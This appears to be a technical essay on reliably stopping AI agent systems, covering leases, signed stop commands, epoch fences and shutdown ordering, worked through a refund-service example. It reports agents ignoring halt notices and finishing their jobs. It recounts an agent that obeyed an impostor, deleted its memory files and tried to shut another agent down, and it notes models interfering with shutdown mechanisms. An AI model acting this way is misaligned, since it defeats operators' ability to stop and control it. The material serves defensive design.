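On an unreliable network, no exchange of messages can guarantee that two components stop together. This is the Two Generals problem, in which two armies must attack at the same time to win, but their generals can communicate only through messengers who may be captured on the way.

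The proof assumes a procedure that guarantees the planner and the worker either both stop at noon or neither does. Among the runs in which both stop, take one with the fewest delivered messages. If its last message had been lost, the sender would still have stopped, because it cannot tell whether the message arrived. The guarantee would then require the receiver to stop too. Both would therefore have stopped with one fewer delivered message, which contradicts the choice of a run with the fewest. The argument fails only if the procedure needs no messages, in which case a component would stop at noon without having received any alarm.

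Adding more acknowledgements can't provide certainty, because the last one is always unconfirmed, but the stop command can still succeed in practice. If each message had an independent 10% chance of being lost, six copies of the command would all fail once in a million attempts, although a cut cable would stop all six.

An emergency stop usually does not need the both-or-neither condition. The planner should stop as soon as its own command arrives, even if the worker has not received one, because waiting would only keep both of them running. The drawback is that some components will still be running for a time after others have stopped.

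The engine may receive an acknowledgement even though its command has not reached every component that must obey it. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) withdrew permission to use tools on a test system of 16 machines. The notice went to two receivers, and each had to pass it on to four gateways, the programs that admit or refuse tool calls. The researchers then blocked one receiver's connection to its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the notice, but its gateways kept admitting calls. Of 225 calls made after the withdrawal, 112 wrote a file or a database record.

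The researchers had assigned those 112 calls to the blocked receiver's gateways, so the proportion does not indicate how often such faults occur, but the test does show that a sender can receive every expected acknowledgement while half the system keeps running. They found the same gap with a live agent that chose each step for itself. The gateways refused all 31 of its later calls when the notice was delivered properly, but 145 changes went through when the notice was stuck at the receiver. Liu and colleagues add that no protocol can ensure that a gateway receives notice of a change while it is unreachable, if messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive.

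### Leases

The engine can stop a component without reaching it if the component runs on a lease, which is permission to act that expires unless renewed. The engine refuses the next renewal, and the component stops when the lease expires. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed the method to keep copies of files consistent across a network. In that design, a crash or a lost message could slow the system but could not make it return wrong data. Similarly, in a shutdown, a broken connection interrupts the service instead of leaving the component uncontrolled.

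A component that loses its connection to the engine can keep acting for at most *L* + *ε* seconds after a shutdown decision, where *L* is the length of its lease in seconds and *ε* is the most seconds its clock can fall behind true time during the lease. The worst case occurs when the engine renews the lease, then the connection fails and the engine decides on a shutdown immediately afterwards. The component continues until its own clock shows that *L* seconds have passed. If the engine decides later, the component has less time left because part of the lease has already run out.

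With a 30-second lease and a clock error of one second, the limit is 31 seconds. At 10 refunds a minute, the worker can send about 5 more refunds in that time. If it depended on a shutdown command that never arrived, it could send all 40 refunds in the queue.

For the limit to hold, the worker must start counting when it sends its renewal request. If it started when the reply arrived, a 20-second wait for the reply would extend the lease by 20 seconds. Metere's system counts from the time it sends the request and also subtracts a safety margin.

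*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proves a similar limit for agents that create sub-agents. The parent agent signs a heartbeat every ten seconds, and a sub-agent must attach a recent one to each request. The service receiving the request checks the heartbeat's age against its own clock, without needing to contact a central server. After the parent stops, its sub-agents can act for at most 41 seconds. This limit includes 30 seconds for the maximum heartbeat age the service accepts and 1 second for clock error. The other 10 seconds are included because a heartbeat records only the ten-second interval in which the parent made it, so the age check can be off by one interval.

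In his tests, with accurate clocks, the measured time was 39.2 seconds, within the predicted limit of 40. When the receiver's clock was 30 seconds slow, the time rose to 70 seconds. If the clock was more than 30 seconds fast, the receiver rejected even fresh heartbeats, so healthy agents lost access.

Deochake also shut down an agent that was directing five workers. With ordinary access tokens, which last an hour, the workers made 175 more tool calls in the 45 seconds he observed them. With heartbeat settings shortened to give a 20-second limit, they made 48 calls in about 12 seconds and made no more after that. In another test, a worker received a planted instruction to ignore authentication errors and keep going. The worker tried 10 more calls, but all failed because the check was outside the agent.

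A time limit gives less protection against a faster agent. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) puts the maximum number of unauthorised actions under a lease at the agent's speed multiplied by the length of the lease. He proposes an allowance instead, which requires the agent to ask for fresh permission after a fixed number of actions. He simulated an agent that performed 100 operations per time step. After the engine withdrew permission, the agent performed 6,000 operations under a 60-step lease, 500 when the engine's command took 5 steps to arrive, and 50 under an allowance of 50.

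An allowance of 3 refunds would therefore limit the refund worker to 3, however fast it works. But each worker has its own allowance, so ten workers could send 30 refunds in total. An idle worker could also keep an unused allowance for weeks, unless the allowance has an expiry time.

The table compares these methods for one refund worker, assuming that a command takes one second to arrive when the connection works.

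| Method | Refunds after the decision, connection working | Refunds after the decision, connection cut | Engine down for five minutes, nothing else wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command only | 0 or 1 | All 40 queued jobs, and more if the planner is running | Refunds continue, and the engine cannot stop them |
| 30-second lease only | About 5 at most | About 5 at most | Refunds stop within 31 seconds |
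| Allowance of 3 only | 3 at most | 3 at most | Refunds stop after 3 at most |
| Command and lease | 0 or 1 | About 5 at most | Refunds stop within 31 seconds |

Combining a command with a lease is best for most components. The command stops a component quickly when the network works, and the lease limits the damage when it doesn't. Deochake's design includes both, with a special heartbeat that triggers an orderly shutdown of sub-agents while the connection lasts.

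### The price of leases

The main drawback of leases, shown in the last column of the table, is that the service cannot run for long without the engine. If the worker renews its 30-second lease every ten seconds, it always has at least about 20 seconds left, so it can survive any shorter outage. An outage of more than 30 seconds stops the worker even though nothing is wrong with it. When the engine returns, every component may also try to renew at the same time.

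A longer lease reduces this risk but lets the worker continue for longer after a stop. A five-minute lease would keep the worker running through a four-minute restart of the engine, but it would also allow 50 refunds after a decision to shut down. AWS recommends that agents be able to finish work already under way during a brief outage of the system that coordinates them. That is good advice for keeping a service available, but the same ability lets a worker continue after a stop. The retailer decides how long to allow this when it sets the length of the lease.

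Lost messages can stop healthy components too. Deochake simulated a network that dropped 10% of heartbeats. Receivers refused 0.15% of legitimate requests when the maximum heartbeat age was 30 seconds, and 1.11% when it was 10 seconds. Sending each heartbeat by two routes reduced the 30-second figure to 0.01%. He assumed that heartbeats are lost independently, so these figures are too optimistic for a real outage, which removes many heartbeats in a row.

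A component can keep doing some of its work after its lease lapses. Metere's system always permits reversible actions and requires a lease only for irreversible ones. Under the same rule, a refund worker with a lapsed lease could not send new payments but could still record the provider's replies to the 3 outstanding ones.

### Genuine and forged stop commands

If a component obeys every stop command, anyone who can send it a message can shut it down. An attacker could forge a command to interrupt the refund service or, for example, to stop only the fraud model, which might leave the worker paying refunds without a fraud check.

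*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent obeyed a stranger who had copied its owner's display name. The stranger, a researcher using the chat service Discord, first asked the agent for private information about other users, and it refused. He then changed his display name to "Chris", the owner's name. The agent detected that his permanent user ID had not changed and refused again. But when he opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier exchange, it accepted the name as proof that he was the owner.

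The agent then deleted the files that held its memory and tool settings for the impostor. The case summary lists a system shutdown among the orders the agent complied with, but the screenshot caption describes only preparations for one. Several researchers had tried to pose as the owner before this attempt succeeded. The agent could recognise an impostor only when it happened to see the evidence.

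In a related experiment, a researcher persuaded the same agent to follow rules in an online document that he could edit. He later added an "Agents' Security Test Day" on which the agent was to make other agents shut down, and the agent sent another agent a manipulative email to try to shut it down. An attacker may therefore send forged stop commands through an agent that the recipient already knows.

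With digital signatures, the agent no longer has to make this judgement. The engine signs each command with a private key, and every component holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. The command should also name its target, carry the current epoch number and expire quickly. Otherwise an attacker could record a genuine stop command and send it again after the service restarts. In Metere's tests, an outsider replayed all 623 heartbeats that the coordinators had recorded, and none of them renewed a lease. The coordinators also rejected a forged report that a healthy process had been tampered with, because it was signed with the wrong key.

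Signatures offer no protection once an attacker controls the equipment that signs or obeys the commands. In the best-known example, the Triton malware, attackers reached the workstation that engineers used to program the Saudi plant's safety controllers. A physical key switch on the controllers can block reprogramming, but someone had left it in the position that allows changes. The new code then failed a comparison between the controllers' redundant processors, which caused the accidental shutdown that exposed the malware. If the code had passed, the plant would have kept running with its safety controllers under the attackers' control.

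Secretly disabling a stop can do more harm than forging one, because the change may go unnoticed until a real emergency. A forged stop is obvious at once, and the plant loses some production. The engine should therefore require stronger proof, such as a physical switch or a second person's approval, for a change to its own rules than for an order to stop.

Leases have a related weakness. An attacker without any key can stop a component by blocking its renewals, which is disruptive but safer than keeping it running. An attacker who steals the key that signs the renewals can keep every component running. Deochake acknowledges that his system cannot cancel a stolen key without contacting each receiver, and he recommends keeping the key in protected hardware that will not release it.

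### A supervisor for agents on shared supercomputers

Metere's system, published in October 2026, combines most of these parts. Researchers increasingly let agents launch simulations on shared supercomputers, where one command can commit thousands of machine-hours. His design wraps every process of such a job in a small supervisor program, which sends regular heartbeat messages to the coordinators. A hardware device attached to the machine signs each message and reports whether the device has detected tampering.

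The coordinators grant a lease only in response to a fresh heartbeat from a device that reports no tampering, and only with the votes the agreement rule requires. The supervisor checks the lease every tenth of a second. It pauses the process when the lease lapses and resumes it when the lease is restored. The supervisor kills the process if the coordinators have expelled it or the device reports tampering.

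Metere tested this with four coordinators and 16 agents, each of which ran its own simulation of a fluid. In one test he killed two of the coordinators, which left one vote too few to renew any lease. All 16 agents paused 7.8 to 7.9 seconds later, as their ten-second leases ran out. The four simulation processes running at the time also paused. The agents sent no requests to their AI model while they were all paused, although one request sent just before the pause still completed. After the coordinators restarted, the agents resumed within about two seconds, and all of them ran to the end.

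In the other test, he simulated the removal of one agent's hardware device. The supervisors killed that agent's simulation 58 milliseconds later, and the other 15 agents finished normally. This stop was more than a hundred times faster than the pause because the supervisor could read the device's state on its own machine, whereas the pause had to wait for the leases to expire.

As expected from the arithmetic, the agreement rule also let two of the four coordinators stall the system. When they refused to vote with the others in a test on an ordinary simulation job, every process paused, although they could not get a false decision approved. Withholding a vote leaves no evidence of misconduct, so the system could not expel them and had to wait for an operator.

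Early versions failed in ways that no calculation would have predicted. In one case, pause signals reached the agents but not the simulations they had launched, because the launching software ran the simulations in a separate session. Metere's supervisor now finds and signals every process that descends from an agent.

These results come from a single computer, so they do not show how the system behaves on a real network with long delays. In the two agent tests, software keys replaced the hardware device, and deleting a file simulated removing it. Metere, whose company sells the device, did unplug a real one during a job with 16 simulation processes. The first process terminated 293 milliseconds later, and the rest followed.

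The more serious limitation is that Metere runs the supervisor under the same user account as the job it supervises, to avoid asking administrators for special privileges. A process that takes control of that account can therefore stop its own supervisor. The coordinators would then refuse to renew the lease and eventually remove the process from their records, but nothing on that machine would pause it.

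## Where a stop takes effect and why cancelling an agent may not stop it

Metere's supervisors stopped his agents by pausing their programs on the machine where they ran. An operator could instead have cut the agents off from their AI model or from the network, and each choice would have left different work running.

### Six places to halt an agent

An agent has two parts: a model, which produces text, and a program, which reads that text and acts on it. The two usually run on different firms' servers. If the model behind the refund service's planner writes an instruction to approve a refund, nothing happens until the planner's program, which holds the database password, carries it out. Perez stresses this division because the program is conventional software. Withdrawing its credentials or cutting its connection stops it from acting, whatever the model writes.

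He identifies six places where someone can halt such a system. The table applies them to the refund service.

| Place | Who usually controls it | What a halt stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Model provider | New output, so the planner makes no more decisions | Programs carry out instructions they already have, and the worker pays the queued jobs |
| Interfaces to tools | Retailer | Calls through the closed interface | The program may retry, use another tool or take another route |
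| The server running the program | Retailer or its cloud provider | The program | Requests already sent, and any copy of the program that starts elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Model provider | The model's answers to requests | The program, including tool calls it has already made |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Computing on those processors | Programs on other machines |
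| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Everything on the local equipment | Programs on other sites, and effects outside the equipment |

The retailer can't tell whether the model or its servers have been halted, because no answer arrives in either case. A provider can refuse output to one customer, but shutting down servers cuts off everyone who depends on them. Shutting down servers may also not be enough, since powerful AI systems run across many computers, as Axios points out.

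Controls on processors are the least developed. Export controls restrict who may acquire advanced chips but do not stop a chip that is already running. Perez cites proposals for a security module that would let a chip work only while it holds a periodically renewed licence key. If the key expired, every program on the chip would stop, whether harmful or not.

Cutting the power may seem the most certain halt, but it can destroy or corrupt the logs that investigators need.

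Perez does not consider his list complete. In the OpenAI incident, a stop could also have taken effect at the channel the agents used to communicate. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages through a shared repository of software components that they were meant only to read. Closing that channel would have left each agent running but made it harder for them to work together.

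Feldgoise and colleagues add the network as a separate level, where an operator can temporarily block one address or cut the connections between many. They also list restrictions on a model's API, the interface through which outside programs call it, and blocks on particular harnesses, the programs that run agents. These measures suit cases where a known customer is misusing a commercial model. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures and more coordination among the firms that control them. This division of control is both a legal and a technical problem.

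In the refund service, a network block would work without the worker's cooperation, but a copy of the worker on a server the block didn't cover could still issue refunds unless the retailer also withdrew the payment key.

### Asking the agent to stop

An operator could also tell the agent to stop. Munirathinam (2026) tested this in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, using agents doing a harmless job. Each agent had to connect to a server, check its disk space, memory, load and busiest processes, and write a summary. After its first or second command, the agent received a notice that the operator had halted the operation and that the agent was to issue no further commands, report what it had done and return control.

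In half the trials, Munirathinam added the notice to the output of the agent's last command, where a server could place such a notice itself. In the other half, he inserted it into the conversation as a message. The agents used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

None of the 40 agents stopped. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, which was essentially the rest of the job. The channel affected only whether they acknowledged the notice. None of the 20 agents that received it in command output mentioned it, while all 20 that received it as a message did. Those that mentioned it tended to finish the work and then report that someone had asked them to stop, sometimes with an apology.

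Two other models behaved differently when Munirathinam repeated the test with the notice in command output. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials and GPT-4o-mini in none. All three models date from 2024 or 2025, so the rates may not apply to newer ones. The variation is still a problem for operators, because replacing an agent's model could change whether the agent obeys a halt.

Munirathinam then moved the decision out of the model. A small piece of code in the program checked every tool result for the halt notice and ended the agent's run when it found one. Across six models, this stopped all 120 runs with a notice and none of the 60 without one. When he left the decision to the agents on the same task, only 28 of 120 stopped, and the agents took 195 further actions in total. The perfect score follows from the design, since the code gives the model no chance to continue.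 But the code acts on any notice with the right wording, so a real system would need the signed commands described earlier.

Some models have interfered with shutdown mechanisms in tests, so the control that enforces a stop has to be somewhere the model cannot access.

A control in the agent's program solves only part of the problem. Munirathinam's code acts after one tool has returned its result and before the model can request another, so it does not interrupt a tool that is still working when an operator cancels the run.

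### Cancelling a tool that is already running

Most developers build agents on a framework, which is ready-made code that calls the model, runs its tools and tracks progress. Frameworks also include functions to pause, cancel and resume a run. Khan tested these functions in six open-source frameworks in July 2026.

His tests need no AI model. Each one is a small scripted workflow in which ordinary functions take the place of the agent's decisions, so the result depends only on the framework. An external effect is represented by a line that the tool writes to a log at the moment when a real tool would send the email or capture the payment. Khan fixed the criterion for failure before each test:

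- **Cancellation** fails if an effect appears in the log after the caller has learned that the run is cancelled.
- **A timeout** fails if an effect appears after the framework has reported that the time limit expired.
- **Resumption** fails if an effect that happened before a pause happens again afterwards.

The table gives his results for the six frameworks and for Temporal, a different kind of system that he tested for comparison.

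| System | Effect after cancellation | Effect after a reported timeout | Work done twice on resumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes, from a worker thread | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes, from a worker thread | No | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes, from a worker thread | Yes | No |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes, from a worker thread | No | No |
| CrewAI | Yes, from a worker thread | No, but it reports the timeout only after the effect | Not tested |
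| LangGraph.js | Yes, in all asynchronous code | Yes | Yes |
| Temporal | Yes, if the task sends no heartbeats | Yes | No |

All six frameworks could therefore report a run as cancelled and still let its effect happen. In the first five, which run in Python, the cause is the worker thread, a separate line of execution within the same program. These frameworks use an event loop, which switches to another task whenever the current one is waiting. A tool that waits without handing control back would freeze the loop, so the framework runs it on a worker thread. Cancelling the run makes the loop stop waiting for the thread, but the thread continues until its function ends.

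Suppose the refund worker is on such a thread, waiting for the fraud model's final check, when the shutdown engine cancels it. The framework reports that the worker has stopped. Two seconds later the fraud model approves the refund and the thread sends the payment, although the engine's log already lists the worker as stopped.

In three Python frameworks, Khan also tested tools that hand control back while they wait, and cancelling them worked. The same logic failed in LangGraph.js, the JavaScript version of LangGraph. JavaScript represents an operation in progress as a promise, an object that will later hold the result, and it cannot interrupt a promise from outside. LangGraph.js accepts an abort signal and reports to the caller that the run has ended, but the operation continues and its effect still happens. Whether a cancellation works can therefore depend on code that the person cancelling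 does not see.

Khan estimates that when a cancellation comes late, the damage is limited to the one effect already in progress. That is reasonable for a tool that makes one payment, but a tool that pays a batch of refunds in a single call could still pay the whole batch.

### Timeouts and repeated work

Like a cancellation, a timeout can fail to stop the work because it only ends the caller's wait. A timeout may cost more, though, because programs often retry an operation that has timed out. If a program retries a refund and the first attempt also goes through, the customer receives two refunds unless the payment provider recognises the repeat.

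The frameworks handle this differently, which suggests that the problem is avoidable. OpenAI's framework does not allow its built-in time limit to be set on a tool that it cannot interrupt. CrewAI keeps the caller waiting past the limit, lets the effect happen and only then reports a timeout. An operator could easily conclude from that report that no payment was made. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in limit for a whole run, so Khan imposed one from the surrounding program.

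Repeated work has a different cause. LangGraph saves its progress between steps, so when it resumes after a pause in the middle of a step, it runs that step again from the beginning, as its documentation describes. If a step sends a payment and then pauses for a person to approve the next action, resuming the run sends the payment again. LlamaIndex, Microsoft's framework and OpenAI's framework passed because they keep a record of completed work.

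A crash can make the outcome less predictable. Khan reported a fault in which LangGraph could save its new position and the results of completed work in either order. After a crash at the same point, one computer repeated the work and another did not. Several other developers reproduced the repetition.

Pausing a run while deciding whether to shut it down may also leave parts of it running. Five of the six frameworks can pause a run until a person approves an action. In all five, an action in a parallel branch of the same step went ahead during the pause, so a rejection came too late to prevent it.

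Khan's scripted tests show that these failures can happen but don't measure how often they do. He also found 13 direct reports of such failures in three frameworks' public bug trackers, six of them about repeated work and two about cancellation. In one of the cancellation reports, part of a LlamaIndex workflow ran to completion after the user's run had ended. These reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate either, because nobody knows how many runs ended properly.

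### What a durable workflow engine solves

One possible solution is to move the agent to a durable-execution engine such as Temporal, which is designed to let long workflows survive crashes. Temporal records the result of each completed task in a journal. If a workflow has to restart, Temporal reads the recorded result instead of repeating the task.

Khan tested this by letting a task produce its effect, shutting down the program that ran the workflow, and making a new program replay the whole history. The effect happened only once.

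The journal did not help with cancellation. Temporal delivers a cancellation to a running task only when the task sends a heartbeat. A task that sent no heartbeats completed its effect after the caller was notified of the cancellation, while the same task with heartbeats stopped in time. A task that exceeded its time limit also completed its effect after Temporal reported the timeout. Temporal's documentation says that tasks must cooperate to be cancelled, so Khan does not count these results as broken promises.

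For the refund service, Temporal would prevent a restarted workflow from repeating a refund that the journal records as complete. But a worker could still send a new refund after a shutdown, unless the developers had made every long task send heartbeats and respond to cancellation.

### A gate in front of every effect

Khan's remedy, SoundGate, leaves the frameworks unchanged and puts a gate between their tools and the outside world. The gate is a separate program, so a fault in a framework's scheduling cannot bypass its decisions. A short wrapper around each tool (22 lines in Python) sends the gate a request and performs the action only if the gate approves it.

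Each request names the run to which it belongs and carries an idempotency key. It also states whether a person has to approve the effect. The gate then applies these rules in order:

1. If an operator has cancelled the run, the gate refuses the request.
2. If the gate has already released a request with the same run and key, it refuses this one as a repeat.
3. If a person has rejected the request before, the gate refuses it again.
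4. If the effect needs approval, the gate holds the request until a person decides.
5. Otherwise the gate releases the request and records that it did so.

The gate checks for cancellation first, so a late approval cannot release a refund from a cancelled run. Cancelling a run also discards any requests the gate is holding for it.

In the earlier example, the thread still receives the fraud model's approval after the cancellation, but the gate rejects its payment request under the first rule. The thread keeps running, so the gate does not save computing time or free a caller who is stuck waiting. If LangGraph repeats a step within a run that is still active, the gate rejects the repeated payment under the second rule. When Khan routed the effects through SoundGate, it blocked every failure he had measured in the six frameworks.

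The second rule works only if the key stays the same when the program repeats the request. A key made from the word "refund" and the order number does this, but a random key generated at each attempt would make every repeat look new. The key must also differ between separate effects. If a customer is entitled to two partial refunds on one order, a key based only on the order number would make the gate refuse the second, though this error is visible and doesn't send money by accident.

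The gate can also cause a refund to be missed. If the worker crashes after the gate releases a refund but before sending the request, the gate will treat the next attempt as a repeat and refuse it. Someone then has to check with the provider whether the customer received the money.

SoundGate recognises repeats only within one run. If the retailer reopens its unfinished cases as new runs after a shutdown, the gate will not connect them with refunds it already released. The worker should therefore also send the provider an idempotency key that stays the same across runs.

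### Refusing late requests with an epoch number

The rule against cancelled runs is a fence, which is a barrier that blocks requests made under authority that has ended, at the point where they would take effect. SoundGate needs a list of the runs to refuse. Cancelling one run is easy, but shutting down the whole refund service would require a complete list, including any runs an agent started a moment ago.

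The list is unnecessary if the engine raises a counter, called the epoch number, at each shutdown. Every request carries the epoch number that was current when its work began, and the gate refuses any request whose number is lower than the gate's own. Khan describes SoundGate's fence as the agent equivalent of the epoch counters in Chubby, ZooKeeper and etcd, which coordinate groups of servers.

Here is how this would work for a refund that is waiting for its fraud check:

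| Time | Event | Number at the gate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | The worker starts a refund under number 7 and requests a fraud check | 7 | The thread waits |
| 12:00:02 | The engine begins a shutdown | 8 | The engine issues no new permissions |
| 12:00:03 | The framework reports that the worker is cancelled | 8 | The thread keeps waiting |
| 12:00:05 | The fraud check arrives, and the thread requests the payment with number 7 | 8 | The gate refuses, because 7 is less than 8 |
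| 14:00:00 | After approval to restart, a worker requests a payment with number 8 | 8 | The gate considers the request |

The gate refuses a request numbered 7 regardless of when the thread sent it, whether the thread's clock is right or whether the thread was notified of the shutdown. The number stays the same even if the request spends an hour in a queue. The gate also refuses such requests from an agent that ignores every instruction to stop.

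The gate still has to receive the new number. If a broken connection leaves it at 7, it will keep admitting old requests, as the gateways did in the tests by Liu and colleagues. Giving the gate its own lease would limit how long this can last.

Components must not be able to choose their own number either, or a compromised worker could write 8 on an old request. The engine can prevent this by signing each permission together with its number, so the gate rejects any altered permission.

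A smaller gap remains between permission and action, because SoundGate permits the action but the tool carries it out. A thread that received permission at 12:00:01 and then stalled could still send the payment at 12:00:05, after the number had changed. The gap shrinks if the gate forwards the payment request itself. It shrinks further if the provider checks the number, but a retailer can rarely make an outside firm do that.

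### What the gate costs and when it fails

SoundGate adds little delay. On one workstation, a request took about 0.053 milliseconds when the gate kept its records only in memory, but in that mode a crash erases its cancellations. In the safer mode, the gate writes each decision to disk before answering, which took about 7 to 11 milliseconds. When many requests arrived together, the safer mode handled about 12,000 a second, while the refund service needs 10 a minute.

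Khan also ran 20 simulated customer-service conversations with the gate in place and every change approved automatically. The gate released all 20 changes the agent requested, with a typical delay of 1.1 milliseconds in conversations that lasted more than half a minute. There was no sign that the gate interferes with ordinary work, but 20 changes are too few to rule out occasional wrongful refusals.

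The gate is a bigger problem for reliability than for speed. A tool must not act if it cannot reach the gate, so an outage of the gate stops every refund. Khan built a version with three copies of the gate that agree on each decision. After he killed the leading copy, another took over within 1.9 seconds and still refused a request that the original leader had already released. With a simulated network delay of 10 milliseconds per round trip, each decision took about 21.5 milliseconds.

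The gate's software can also have bugs. During development, random testing exposed one that could release the same held request twice. Khan fixed it and later used a program to check nearly 75 million possible states of a model of the gate's logic, which found no violations. That check covers the gate's rules, but not the network, the disk or the code around the tools.

The guarantee holds only if no effect bypasses the gate, so a single forgotten tool can break it. If the retailer gates card payments but forgets the tool that issues store credit, an agent that cannot send a card refund may issue credit instead, and the gate would have no record of it. Adding the code to a known tool is quick, but finding every tool that can change something outside the system takes most of the work. Showing that all the fences together leave no route open is a separate task, part of proving that the shutdown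 is complete.

Khan offers a program that searches the code for tools that call outside services directly, but it can miss calls that the code assembles while running. A stronger method uses the operating system to block every network connection from the tool's process except the one to the gate. He tested this with the five Python frameworks. A tool that tried to connect elsewhere received an error, so a tool that someone forgot to route through the gate would fail the first time it was used.

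These network restrictions do not cover files or memory that the process shares with other programs. An agent could write a refund into a file that another program later reads and pays. Khan tested an unwrapped tool on three such routes: a file, a local connection and shared memory. The tool got through on all three until he added a filter to the operating system, which blocked them all. His restrictions work only on Linux and confine only the processes the operator applies them to. If an engineer's laptop also holds the payment key, a script on that laptop can still send refunds while the gate blocks every request from the worker.

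## The order in which components are stopped

A gate in front of every payment lets the shutdown engine stop money leaving the refund service before any component has stopped. The components must still reach their safe states, and they depend on each other to do so. If the order database closes first, the worker can't record the replies to its 3 outstanding payments. If the planner keeps running after the worker has stopped, the queue fills with unprocessed refunds. The engine can derive a sensible order from the dependency graph, but the failure that caused the shutdown may require a different one.

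### From the dependency graph to a stopping order

The procedure has six steps:

1. For each component, record which others it needs answers from and which others it sends work to.
2. Draw an arrow from one component to another in both cases. The arrow means "stops before".
3. Wherever the arrows form a circle, merge the components in it into one group.
4. List the groups so that every arrow points forwards.
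5. Set a time limit for the controlled stop of each group.
6. Stop the groups in order. If a group passes its limit, stop it immediately and go on to the next.

The fourth step is a topological sort. The engine finds a group with no arrow pointing to it, adds it to the end of the list, deletes it along with its arrows, and repeats. Such a group always exists. If every remaining group had an arrow pointing to it, following the arrows backwards would eventually lead to a group already passed, because the number of groups is finite. The arrows would then form a circle, but the third step has already merged all the circles. When several groups have no arrow pointing to them at the same time, the engine can stop them in parallel, because none of them has to wait for another.

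The shutdown stops intake first because no other component sends it work, and because the rest of the system can't finish while new work keeps arriving. If *N* jobs are waiting, the worker completes *s* jobs per minute, and new jobs arrive at a rate of *a* per minute, the queue empties in *N* / (*s* − *a*) minutes. With 40 jobs waiting and a worker that completes 10 per minute, the queue empties in 4 minutes if arrivals stop, or 20 minutes if 8 jobs per minute keep arriving. If 10 or more arrive per minute, the queue never empties.

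Components that send work usually stop before those that receive it, for a similar reason. If the receiver stops first, the sender will collect errors, retry, or look for another route, and an agent may find an inventive one. A component that needs answers from another also usually stops first, because it can't finish its work once the other has stopped. At Lac-Mégantic, for example, the locomotive should have been shut down only after something else was holding the train.

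Shared storage stops last because almost every other component writes to it while stopping. In the refund service, the planner, the worker and the email agent all have arrows leading to the order database, which has no outgoing arrows.

### The refund service in 276 seconds

The refund service contains two circular dependencies. The worker and the fraud model depend on each other. The queue and the worker do too, because the queue sends jobs to the worker and the worker notifies the queue when it finishes each one. The worker is in both circular dependencies, so the engine merges the queue, worker and fraud model into one group.

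The table gives the expected time for each controlled stop and a limit that the retailer might set.

| Stage | Controlled stop | Expected seconds | Limit in seconds | If the limit passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake agent | Opens no more cases | 1 | 2 | The engine blocks its connections |
| Planner agent | Saves its open cases without deciding them | 20 | 30 | The engine kills it, and someone must reconstruct any unsaved cases |
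| Queue, worker and fraud model | Pay the 40 queued jobs and record the results | 240 | 300 | The gate refuses further payments, and unpaid jobs stay in the queue |
| Email agent | Sends the last messages | 10 | 20 | Unsent messages wait |
| Order database | Writes its last changes to disk and closes | 5 | 10 | The engine kills it, and it repairs itself from its log when it restarts |
| **Total** | | **276** | **362** | |

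The shutdown should therefore take about 276 seconds, and about six minutes at most if the immediate stops work. The 276 seconds is a slight overestimate, because the worker keeps paying refunds while the intake agent and planner stop. It pays about 3 of the 40 in that time, so the whole shutdown would take about 255 seconds.

Draining the queue takes most of that time but isn't required for safety. If the queue keeps its jobs on disk, the worker can leave the unsent ones there and wait only for replies to payments it has already sent. The whole shutdown then takes 46 seconds if those replies arrive within 10 seconds. Draining is worth the extra time when the jobs are sound, because customers receive their money and staff have fewer cases to sort out later.

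Merging components into a group puts them at the same place in the list but doesn't set their order within the group. The retailer has to find a link it can cut safely. The fraud model can go four minutes without updates from new results, so the engine stops those updates first. The worker then drains the queue while the fraud model is still checking refunds, and stops before the model does. Cutting the other link would leave the worker paying unchecked refunds.

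If every agent in a system can message every other, all the agents form one circle, so the procedure puts them in a single group without setting an order for stopping them. The system's designers would then have to decide which messages an agent can do without during a shutdown.

### Reverse start-up order

Common server software already follows part of this procedure. On most Linux computers, the program systemd starts and stops the other services. If an administrator specifies that the worker starts after the database, systemd also stops the worker before the database. It sends each service a signal to stop and, by default, kills any service still running after 90 seconds.

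Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines, sometimes stops the copies of a program in the reverse of the order they started, but it does not work out an order among separate applications. By default, it gives a program 30 seconds to finish before forcing it to stop, enough for the refund worker to pay 5 of its 40 refunds. Kubernetes tells a program to finish at about the same time as it starts removing it from the list of programs that receive requests, so new requests can briefly reach a program that is already shutting down. Developers often add a short delay so that requests stop arriving before the program starts to shut down.

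Stopping components in the reverse of their starting order is a good default, since a component that needed another to start often needs it to finish. But this order doesn't account for dependencies that arise only while the system is running. For example, the refund worker can start when the payment provider is unreachable, but it can't stop cleanly until the provider has responded.

### How Facebook drained a data centre

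Facebook faced the same problem with hundreds of services at once. *Maelstrom* (Veeraraghavan, Meza et al., 2018) describes the system Facebook used to empty a failing data centre by redirecting requests to healthy ones. Each service has a runbook, which lists tasks and shows which must finish before others begin. Maelstrom combines these into one runbook for the data centre and runs independent tasks in parallel.

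The runbook for a messaging service has two tasks. Maelstrom first sends new sessions elsewhere, then closes the remaining ones so that users reconnect to another data centre. The second task can't begin until the number of open sessions has fallen below a set level. Maelstrom runs checks like this one before and after each task, using traffic measurements to confirm that its commands worked.

Identifying the dependencies between services took much of the effort. Engineers questioned the team behind each service, traced the calls between services and studied logs. They then joined the resulting chains of dependencies wherever two chains shared a service. They still missed some dependencies. In one test, web traffic returned to a data centre while a service it depended on was still drained. Errors rose in proportion to the traffic until an operator restored that service more than five hours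 later.

The table shows how long Maelstrom took to empty a data centre in a real disaster. For comparison, Veeraraghavan and colleagues estimated how long it would take to drain the services one after another by adding up their individual times.

| Traffic drained | With Maelstrom | One service at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Main website | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Everything that users see | 40 minutes | About 4.4 hours |
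| All services, including internal ones | 110 minutes | About 11.5 hours |

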